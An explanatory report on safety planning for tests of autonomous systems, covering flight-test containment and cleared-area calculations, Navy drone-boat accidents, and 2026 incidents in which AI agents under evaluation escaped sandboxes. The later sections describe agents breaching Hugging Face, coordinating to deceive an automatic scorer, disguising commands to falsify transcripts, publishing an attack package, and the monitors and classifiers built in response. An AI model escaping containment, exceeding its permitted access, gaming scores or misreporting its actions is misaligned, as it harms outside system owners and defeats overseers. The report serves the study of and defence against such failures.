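Eight flight testers compared the two plans. Six found the STPA plan easier to understand, seven found it more informative, and seven found it easier to put into practice. Montes reports both seven-out-of-eight results as statistically significant, but his test is unreliable for so few people. An exact calculation gives a 7% chance of a split at least that uneven if testers had no preference. Montes had also written the STPA plan, and the participants knew it.

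The Department of Defense describes a later case that is closer to the team's aircraft, an STPA study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The required safety and airworthiness processes were already complete, but the analysts found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. One concern was that the manoeuvre for passing control from the software to a person might be unsafe. The case supports analysing the stop as carefully as the behaviour it is meant to stop. It doesn't show how many accidents the changes prevented.

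The department warns that the quality of STPA's results depends heavily on the analysts' skill, and that the method does not calculate how likely an accident is. The analysis can also be hard to fit into a tight schedule. Montes estimated that even a well-prepared team would have needed about 40 hours for his small project.

### Risk levels and independent review

MIL-STD-882E, the standard that ranks ways of reducing risk, also sets a risk level for each combination of severity and probability.

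| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A death counts as catastrophic, while the loss of a $200,000 aircraft counts as marginal. The table rates both a probable loss of that aircraft and a remote chance of killing someone as "serious". The team may well accept the first risk and refuse the second, so it should record each separately rather than report only the highest level. Under the standard, a higher risk needs approval from a more senior official.

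Choosing the row is difficult for a learned controller because, as the standard acknowledges, past data cannot establish how often software will fail. The standard therefore grades software by how severe an accident it could cause and how much control it has. Software falls into a less demanding control category if independent safety equipment has time to intervene. If the accident could kill someone, though, both this category and the more demanding one require the most rigorous checks.

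The team can avoid guessing by assuming that the controller will misbehave on every flight and measuring only the containment and the exposure.

At Edwards, a board of senior engineers and operators from outside the test squadron reviews each safety plan. The estimated risk level determines which manager must approve the plan. Most plans predicted that the system would work as designed, so it was largely up to the reviewers to ask what would happen if it didn't.

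One safety officer told Montes about a review of a fighter that was due to drop two new fuel tanks, one from each wing. The officer wanted the team to prepare for one tank sticking. The board did not act on this, because the contractor's calculations showed that both tanks were almost certain to drop. On the flight, one stuck. The crew had no procedure for flying with a tank on only one side, but they landed safely.

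An independent board is useful only if it can change the plan. For the team's aircraft, a reviewer might ask what happens if the termination device works on one wing but not the other. Even if the designer considers this nearly impossible, the team can calculate where the aircraft would come down and decide whether the cleared area is large enough. The calculation takes an afternoon and does not require anyone to agree on how likely the failure is.

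### Building up to the full aircraft

The team orders its tests from low to high hazard and moves to the next step only if the results of the current one support it. The Department of Defense recommends starting in simulation and then using surrogate platforms, which are substitute aircraft whose behaviour engineers already know well. Even a foam hobby aircraft can supply useful data. The department's example goes from simulated physics to a small uncrewed aircraft, then to a fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the aircraft meant for service.

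| Step | What flies | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulation | 3,000 searches in varied winds without leaving the square |
| 2 | A 2-kilogram foam model | Controller and stop commands work on real hardware |
| 3 | Full aircraft under autopilot, with the learned controller's commands only recorded | No recorded command would have broken a limit |
| 4 | Full aircraft under the learned controller for 10 seconds at a time, in calm air | No unexplained behaviour |
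| 5 | Full search in calm air | The aircraft stays inside the square without help from the monitor |
| 6 | Full search in wind, raised by 2 metres per second at a time | The same result at each wind speed |

The foam model flies at 12 metres per second and carries 144 joules of kinetic energy. The full aircraft carries 20,000 joules, about 139 times as much, so it is safer to discover a reversed steering command on the model. In step 4, the full aircraft can travel only 400 metres under the learned controller before the autopilot resumes control. If each attempt begins at the centre of the search area, 500 metres from the nearest edge, the aircraft cannot leave the area in that distance.

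A surrogate is less informative if the controller has to change to fly it. A controller that orders "turn left" can work on both aircraft if each has an autopilot that carries out the order. One that moves the control surfaces directly would probably need retraining for the foam model, and the team would then be testing a different controller. The department recommends common interfaces so that the same software can run on different platforms.

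Build-up also limits who is exposed to a manoeuvre the first time it is flown. In the formation project, a third aircraft carrying a photographer could join only for manoeuvres that the other two had flown without trouble on an earlier flight.

A learned controller can fail at a wind speed between two at which it succeeded, so the team keeps the full containment in place throughout. The team also changes only one condition at a time, because if it raised the wind limit and installed a new camera on the same day, it would have trouble telling which change caused a wrong turn.

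### How much land to clear

Before the full aircraft flies, the team has to decide how much land to keep empty. Suppose the aircraft flies straight out of its permitted area at 40 metres per second. The range safety officer needs 8 seconds to see this, decide and terminate the flight, and in that time the aircraft covers 40 × 8 = 320 metres.

The aircraft then falls from 300 metres. Ignoring air resistance, this takes √(2 × 300 / 9.81), or about 7.8 seconds. It keeps its forward speed of 40 metres per second, so it travels another 313 metres. The total is 633 metres from the termination line to the point of impact, before any allowance for wind or error.

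| Case | Before termination takes effect (m) | During descent (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 320 | 313 | 633 |
| Tailwind of 10 m/s | 400 | 391 | 791 |
| Officer needs 12 seconds | 480 | 313 | 793 |
| Height of 600 m | 320 | 442 | 762 |
| Engine stops, but the aircraft glides 10 m for each metre it descends | 320 | 3,000 | 3,320 |

The last row shows why this aircraft needs a device that prevents gliding. A parachute would soften the impact but could also carry the aircraft farther. Descending at 5 metres per second, it would stay in the air for a minute and drift 600 metres in the same wind.

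The team starts with 791 metres because it will test in winds of up to 10 metres per second. It increases this to 900 metres to allow for position errors and scattered wreckage. If the termination line encloses a square 2 kilometres across, adding 900 metres on every side gives a cleared area 3.8 kilometres across, or 14.4 square kilometres.

The learned controller can use only part of the inner square, because an abort needs room as well. If the aircraft is heading for the termination line with a tailwind, it gets about 450 metres closer while the monitor takes a second to react and the autopilot turns it away at a bank angle of 30 degrees. The team therefore puts the abort line 500 metres inside the termination line, which leaves a search area 1 kilometre across. Testing the controller over one square kilometre requires more than 14 square kilometres of empty land.

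The same distances limit how long the aircraft can fly without a link. If both links fail as it crosses the termination line, it has to terminate itself within the same 8 seconds. A 30-second timer would let it travel 1,500 metres with a tailwind, beyond the edge of the cleared area, before it began to fall. A longer timer requires more land or an onboard computer that checks the boundary.

### Whether the range should allow the flight

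The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (RCC 323-18, 2018) helps range commanders decide whether an experimental aircraft is safe to fly. It advises them to examine how the team manages risk, the danger to people, property and other aircraft, and whether the safeguards will work. It is advisory, and each range decides how to include it in its own rules. It gives no formula for the cleared area, so the team has to justify a calculation like the one above.

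The simplest way to meet the criterion for people on the ground is to keep the flight over unpopulated land. The team must verify that the land is empty by watching it or fencing it off. If necessary, the team must also fit an independent, highly reliable system that keeps the aircraft from leaving that area. An automatic return route counts as containment only if it also stays over empty land.

Otherwise, the Range Commanders Council asks for fewer than one expected casualty per million flight hours. Suppose the aircraft crashes once in 100 hours and its wreckage can injure anyone within an area of 100 square metres, or 0.0001 square kilometres. With one person per square kilometre, the expected number of casualties per hour is

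0.01 × 0.0001 × 1 = 0.000001

which is exactly one per million hours. An aircraft this unreliable therefore needs land with less than one person per square kilometre. If it crashed only once in 10,000 hours, it could meet the same limit with almost 100 people per square kilometre. A new learned controller has no record to support such a figure, so the team does better to rely on empty land.

If the team lacks the data for this calculation and cannot fully contain the hazard, the range may accept a qualitative assessment. The official who approves the flight must then understand the limits of the assessment and accept the remaining risk. The team must leave the test out unless there is a compelling need for its results.

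### Starting and stopping a run

The team writes its limits as numbers, since people under pressure can easily disagree about whether an aircraft is "behaving oddly".

| Condition | Start only if | Abort if | Terminate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Below the limit for this step | Above the limit for 10 seconds | Not a reason by itself |
| Position | Two sources agree within 10 m | They differ by more than 20 m | Neither source has worked for 3 seconds |
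| Boundary | The aircraft is inside the search area | It crosses the abort line | It crosses the termination line |
| Radio links | Both work | The control link is lost for 2 seconds | Both links are lost for 8 seconds |
| Cleared area | Observers confirm that it is empty | Anyone enters | Not a reason by itself |

When someone enters the cleared area, an abort is safer than termination, which could drop the aircraft on them. The autopilot can circle over another part of the area until observers have led the person out.

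Anyone who sees a danger, including the most junior observer, may call for an abort. The safety supervisor sends the abort command before asking for the reason. The Range Commanders Council also calls for designated safety monitors who can stop operations if the team exceeds a limit or neglects a safety measure. A monitor might stop a run because an observer has left their post, even if the aircraft is flying perfectly.

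Only the range safety officer may order termination, because a mistaken order would destroy the aircraft. After an abort, the test director may restart the run only if the officer agrees. This makes a test easier to stop than to resume, which makes sense because a needless abort delays the test by a few minutes.

### Breaking things before take-off

The council asks for evidence that the team has tested each safeguard and can either monitor it in flight or check it beforehand. On this aircraft, the team removes the propeller before each run and checks every stop path by injecting a fault.

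| Stop path | Injected fault | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's abort | Freeze the learned controller's computer, then send the command | The autopilot takes control within 1 second |
| Monitor | Supply a false position beyond the abort line | The autopilot takes control without a command |
| Lost control link | Switch off the control transmitter | The autopilot selects the return route after 2 seconds |
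| Termination command | Disconnect the main battery, then send the command | The control surfaces lock within 1 second |
| Loss of both links | Switch off both transmitters | The control surfaces lock after 8 seconds |

The faults make these checks more informative than pressing the buttons on a healthy aircraft. For example, an abort command that passes through the learned controller's computer will work in an ordinary check but fail when that computer freezes.

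The checks also create a danger, because someone might leave a false position in the monitor or a battery disconnected. The team therefore finishes by confirming that every sensor reading is real and every switch is back in place, then refits the propeller under a separate procedure.

A radio that works at 50 metres may not work at 2 kilometres, so the aircraft starts each flight on autopilot while the supervisor sends an abort from the far side of the area and measures the delay. If the delay exceeds 1 second, the abort line is in the wrong place and the aircraft returns.

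### After an abort

Suppose the aircraft crosses the abort line in a light wind and the autopilot brings it back. The team first copies the data from the aircraft and the ground station, because restarting a computer would erase its memory. It records the exact version of the controller, and each person writes down what they saw before discussing it.

The team investigates both the wrong turn and the stop. If the autopilot took 3 seconds to gain control when the plan allowed 1, the containment worked worse than expected, even though nothing was damaged. The team uses the recorded times to recalculate the abort line.

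Engineers replay the controller's inputs in simulation, changing them one at a time, to find out why it turned. They may find that it turns whenever the sun is at a certain angle, or they may find no clear cause. The Range Commanders Council allows three ways to manage hazards that come from limited knowledge: preparing for the possible outcomes, changing or dropping the test, or having the responsible official accept specific outcomes. Here the team might return to the 10-second attempts of step 4 and fly only under cloud until it knows more.

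Some aborts need less work. If the wind exceeded its limit and the aircraft responded correctly, the director can wait for calmer air. At Edwards, by contrast, a project stops and undergoes a new safety review when one of the hazards in its plan occurs.

### Which tests to repeat after a change

What the team repeats after a change depends on which evidence the change affects.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
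|---|---|
| Retrained controller | All simulations, then the build-up from the first step it could affect, with the monitor active |
| New monitor threshold | Staged approaches to every boundary and all fault checks |
| New control radio | Range, delay and lost-link tests |
| Heavier battery | Turning, speed and descent measurements, then the cleared-area calculation |
| New layout of the supervisor's screen | Stop drills with the people who will use it |

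Retraining leaves the team's measurements of the termination device valid, just as the X-62A's safety trips stayed the same while its software changed.

The Department of Defense notes that automatically generated simulations are easy to reproduce, so the team can run the same 3,000 searches on the old and new controllers. The team should also add new searches. If developers trained the new controller on the exact search that went wrong, success in that search is little evidence of how it will perform in similar conditions. A search with the sun 5 degrees lower is a better check of whether they have solved the problem.

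### Two accidents with Navy drone boats

In July 2025, the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another boat struck the stalled boat's side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the two boats. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported this account, and TRT World published it.

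Weeks earlier, a different BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. This single anonymous account is not enough to establish which command failed or whether anyone had ordered the second boat to stop.

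The collision suggests that when one vehicle stops unexpectedly and becomes an obstacle, the plan's abort criteria should apply to every vehicle that could reach it. A boat 300 metres away, travelling at 15 metres per second, arrives in 20 seconds. That is much too little time to diagnose a software problem, so the team should stop or divert the other boats first. Before the run, it should also check that one command can reach all of them, including boats from different manufacturers.

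The towing accident involved a risk that arises at the end of a test, when people are close to a machine they may think is switched off. A hazard analysis limited to autonomous runs would miss this risk. The plan should also cover launch, recovery and towing, and require someone to disconnect the engine's power or fuel before anyone attaches a line. A stop command alone is weaker protection, because another command could restart the engine.

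### The argument over speed

Critics of slow review argue that it delays the flights that would reveal problems. A software engineer told Montes that certifying a new software capability as airworthy typically took six to eight months and 4,000 hours of work. A team that retrains its controller every month would have several newer versions before it could fly the first. In a war, the delay may also leave soldiers without equipment they need.

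Under the "fail fast" approach, a team tests early, accepts that some vehicles will break, and uses what it learns in the next version. The Department of Defense supports part of this approach: it recommends repeated experiments to explore unknown behaviour early, with flexible criteria for success and openly documented technical risks. A Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that the boat tests were part of a "competitive and iterative approach". A month of review before a test would probably cost more than losing a foam aircraft in an empty field.

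But the department warns against a "fail fast" culture of impatience, which can produce fragile designs that fail dangerously. Fast testing can also slow a programme. After the collision, according to TRT World, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety. T.X. Hammes of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, saw a broader problem in asking an organisation used to taking years over decisions to suddenly move fast.

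Much of the disagreement depends on who would be harmed by a failure. A developer can choose to risk its own aircraft, but it cannot make that choice for a person in a support boat. The team can therefore review the containment thoroughly and let the controller change quickly within it.

Suppose a full review takes four weeks and each controller needs a week of flying. Testing ten controllers with a full review each would take 50 weeks. If the team reviews the containment once and then spends one working day checking each new controller with it, the total falls to 16 weeks. The shorter check is justified only while the speed, height, cleared area and containment equipment stay within what the board approved. If an eleventh controller needs to fly at 60 metres per second, the 900-metre margin is no longer enough, and the board has to review the plan again.

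## Testing software agents that act on computers and networks

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, write files and open web pages as well as produce text. It can do damage on any computer it can reach through a network, whereas the uncrewed aircraft can only hurt people where it comes down, which is why it needs 900 metres of empty land beyond its boundary.

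In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

### How to contain an agent

To test whether an agent can exploit a flaw in a practice program, the team runs the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment from which it should be able to reach only that program. This isolation serves the same purpose as the cleared land in a flight test.

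The team also limits the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems. A key that opens one folder and expires when the run ends is of little use to an agent that gets out. Logs of each command and network connection belong on a machine that the agent can't write to, so that it can't alter them.

To halt the test, the team needs one command that stops every copy of the agent and every program the copies have started, and prevents new copies from launching. The team then has to repair any effects outside the test, for example by cancelling stolen passwords, deleting accounts the agent created and telling the owners of the systems it entered.

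Most of these measures have counterparts in flight testing, but they fail in different ways. A range safety officer can see on a map when an aircraft leaves the cleared area, but a sandbox's boundary is a collection of settings, and one of them can be wrong without anything looking different on the screen. For example, a sandbox with no internet connection of its own may still be connected to a shared server that has one.

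A test may also run thousands of copies of an agent at once. Suppose one run in 10,000 escapes. In a test of 20,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or 86%. Even 300 trial runs without an escape would not rule out an escape rate of about 1%, which would mean about 200 escapes in the full test. The copies may also affect each other, since one that leaves a note where the others can find it can lead hundreds to take the same route.

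Finally, stopping an agent may not end the harm, whereas an aircraft on the ground with its engine off is mostly harmless. Any data the agent copied is still wherever the agent sent it, and a stolen password works until someone cancels it.

### Warnings at OpenAI before the breach

An incident report OpenAI published in August 2026 describes an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks requires an agent to exploit a specified flaw in a program. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. A sandbox without direct internet access was supposed to contain the agents, but they could install software from an internal package server, and flaws in that server gave them a way out.

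| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the package server | An internal team observes forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the internal network | Responders trace this to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package server fails under heavy agent activity, and responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it | OpenAI takes it offline, rebuilds it and resumes the evaluations on 7 July |
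| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server | No alert until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and contains the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In early July, its responders fixed the flaw they had found, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered. Under the Edwards rule of stopping for a new safety review, the evaluation would have ended by 27 June.

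### Nine days to identify the source

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to a timeline by the blogger Dubach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.

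OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems led investigators to files that other agents had stored on an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face passwords, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first entered Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that its own test was probably responsible. It announced this a day later.

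An aircraft that crashes outside the test range carries a registration number, so the finder knows whom to call. A test team could do the same for its agents by routing their permitted traffic through addresses registered in its name, with a telephone number that someone always answers. These addresses would not identify an agent that escaped by another route and used stolen accounts, as these agents did, so the team also has to compare its own logs with reports of attacks elsewhere.

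Stopping the agents was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Some of that day's agents used a different model and had regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind, which new agents could use whether or not the earlier runs were still active.

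By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked new launches of the evaluation. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, teams reported that they had shut down all work on the family of research models mainly responsible. But on 29 July, ten days after the first stop, OpenAI found and shut down one more version. A team on the harbour boat can see whether the engine has stopped, but a company that runs models on many computer clusters needs an accurate list of every copy to confirm that they have all stopped.

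### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another sent over 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. Activity declined after many of the runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

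Impossible tasks seem to have set this off. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On both OpenAI's account and that of Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get a better test score, but the accounts differ on what the agents wanted from it. OpenAI describes a search for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be working out how the automatic scorer operated so that they could deceive it.

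The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small deceptions, in which the agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if a log accurately recorded a misleading command. A team should therefore compare the transcript with network and operating system records, which the agent does not write.

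OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own response. The times of the alerts and shutdowns therefore come only from OpenAI. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They also had to use AI agents to read much of the material, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review the investigation of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. METR had by then documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

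### Open connections at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's agents had to break through a boundary, but on 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three cases in which models did not have to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models, which were running without cyber safeguards and had been told they had no internet access, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems belonging to three organisations.

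One model published a software package that could attack computers. According to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, the model had correctly reasoned that this would be a real attack if its environment was real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the package ran on 15 systems. Ending the run did not remove the package from those systems, so their owners had to find and remove it.

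The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A 5% sample, for example, would have a 14% chance of including at least one of three bad runs.

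The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given the agent internet access, so the only boundary was the scope of the task. On 4 August, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. There were 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs with internet access, or about one run in 12. At that rate, a test of 20,000 runs would include more than 1,600 with at least one unauthorised action.

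Cases at Meta and Google also involved an outside tester, the security company Irregular. When one organisation supplies the model and another supplies the sandbox, each might assume the other has checked the connection. The test plan should name the person who checks it before every run.

### Anthropic's new rules for testers

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since resumed both kinds of evaluation under new rules.

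Sandboxes now have no internet access by default, and someone must verify this before each evaluation. The tester also has the model look for a way out under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it finds one. Ideally, this search takes place inside a second sandbox. It is similar to staging emergencies for a boat, except that the model being tested is also the best available tool for finding gaps in the sandbox.

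Testers must also confirm that every task has a solution. They must write limits into the prompt as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than as claims that there is no connection. The instruction still makes sense if a connection is open by mistake, but an agent that notices the claim is false may conclude that the whole environment is simulated.

Anthropic also built a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into permitted and suspicious, to monitor each run. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a form of runtime assurance for software, but judging an agent's commands is harder than measuring distance with a sensor, because the same command may be a legitimate step in one task and an attack in another.

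Some of the danger comes from training. Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks and had resumed most of them by the end of August. It modified the classifier it used on these tasks so that training would not reward the model for evading it. A model that learns to evade a classifier poses the same problem as a robot that learns to disable its off switch. During an earlier freeze, in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for defects, including tasks that rewarded cheating.

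To see what flawed training environments can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to complete its task. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several publicly available models. Another language model simulated the results of every command, so the experiment can't show how often a real escape would succeed, but it does show that flawed training environments can lead a model to attempt one.

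In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Those audits now include a deliberately misconfigured task that has no permitted solution. A model that passes may still behave differently in a longer test, so passing does not justify loosening the sandbox.

### Pauses and monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI suspended access to a model built for long tasks before the company understood the July breach. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees using the model had seen failures that earlier evaluations missed. The company added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, which may look harmful even when a single command in them does not, and then restored limited use.

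In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It moved its safety and alignment work into more secure environments first, while many other workloads stayed paused.

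Under the new rules, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious breach, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

An hour is short compared with the days that passed in July, but the agents moved faster than that. Twenty-six minutes after they first obtained data from a Hugging Face production machine, they had posted working credentials on their message board. A response that started then would have been too late to keep the credentials from spreading. The team has a better chance if it responds when the agents escape the sandbox, before they have chosen a target.

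When OpenAI replayed the July records to test its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what the agents had done when they built the monitors.

A fairer test came on 20 September, when a model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the live internet and contact an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models until 1 October. The monitors worked much faster than those in July, but the sandbox had failed again after two months of strengthening.

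### Safety cases and offline training

On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable, and other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any reinforcement-learning run on its most advanced models continues. It describes full safety cases as a goal and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

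OpenAI has proposed that developers attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, store transcripts where nobody can alter them, and have serious alerts pause a run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. These guidelines cover training by reinforcement learning, but not later use of the model by employees and customers. Because they are the company's own proposals, OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

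In October, OpenAI explained how it had resumed training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of saved web material where agents can practise browsing without touching live sites. OpenAI also had teams of agents search for ways out. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), the company said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

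Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents found flaws in almost every service still connected to the outside, which gave them limited internet access. The agents also escaped from virtual machines and exchanged messages through shared hardware without any network connection. OpenAI repaired many of the flaws, but its claim to contain the agents still depends partly on noticing them in time.

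OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) accepts this, stating that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that research workloads now stop producing output within 35 seconds of a stop command. In the September incident, up to 18 minutes passed before the alert was raised and human review began, about 30 times as long. Most of the remaining delay therefore comes before anyone gives the command. OpenAI has also addressed this delay, with an automatic stop when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

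### Should agents be tested on the live internet?

Agents that book trips or manage accounts will have to work on live websites, but a saved page can't take an order or change a price partway through a task. Like a simulated harbour, a test on saved pages leaves out ways the real environment reacts. If the developer never tests on live sites, customers and site owners will be the first to discover how the agent behaves there.

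The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, citing TechCrunch, reports that former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler expects cutting data centres off from the internet to add heavy overhead. It also reports that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' live access in October, so OpenAI is not alone in accepting some of that overhead.

The case against live tests is that the owners of outside systems have not agreed to take part. A flight team can test over uninhabited land, but almost every internet address belongs to someone. In the earlier calculation, the chance *e* that an escaped agent finds someone to harm is therefore close to 1, so the risk of the test depends almost entirely on how often the agent misbehaves and how often containment fails.

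Tests of maximum hacking ability should stay offline. They require the developer to remove the safeguards, which makes them the most dangerous tests to run near real systems. Live access adds little, because engineers can copy a vulnerable program into the sandbox. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation".

A test of the finished product is a better candidate because the product's safeguards stay on. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software of its commercial coding product reduced its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by more than 99%. The improvement may be smaller in other tasks. Even a hundredfold reduction in AISI's rate of one run in 12 would leave about 16 runs with an unsanctioned action in every 20,000. The team should start with a few dozen runs, on sites whose owners have agreed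 to the test and with accounts created for it.

Letting agents read the web only through a controlled gateway may not stop them from acting on it. In May, agents used such a gateway at OpenAI to create material on Hugging Face with other people's credentials. Anthropic decides on live access case by case, depending on whether it and the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its permitted scope. That condition is reasonable for reversible actions, but halting a run after an agent has published a file or sent a message to a stranger is too late, so the monitor has to check such actions before they happen.
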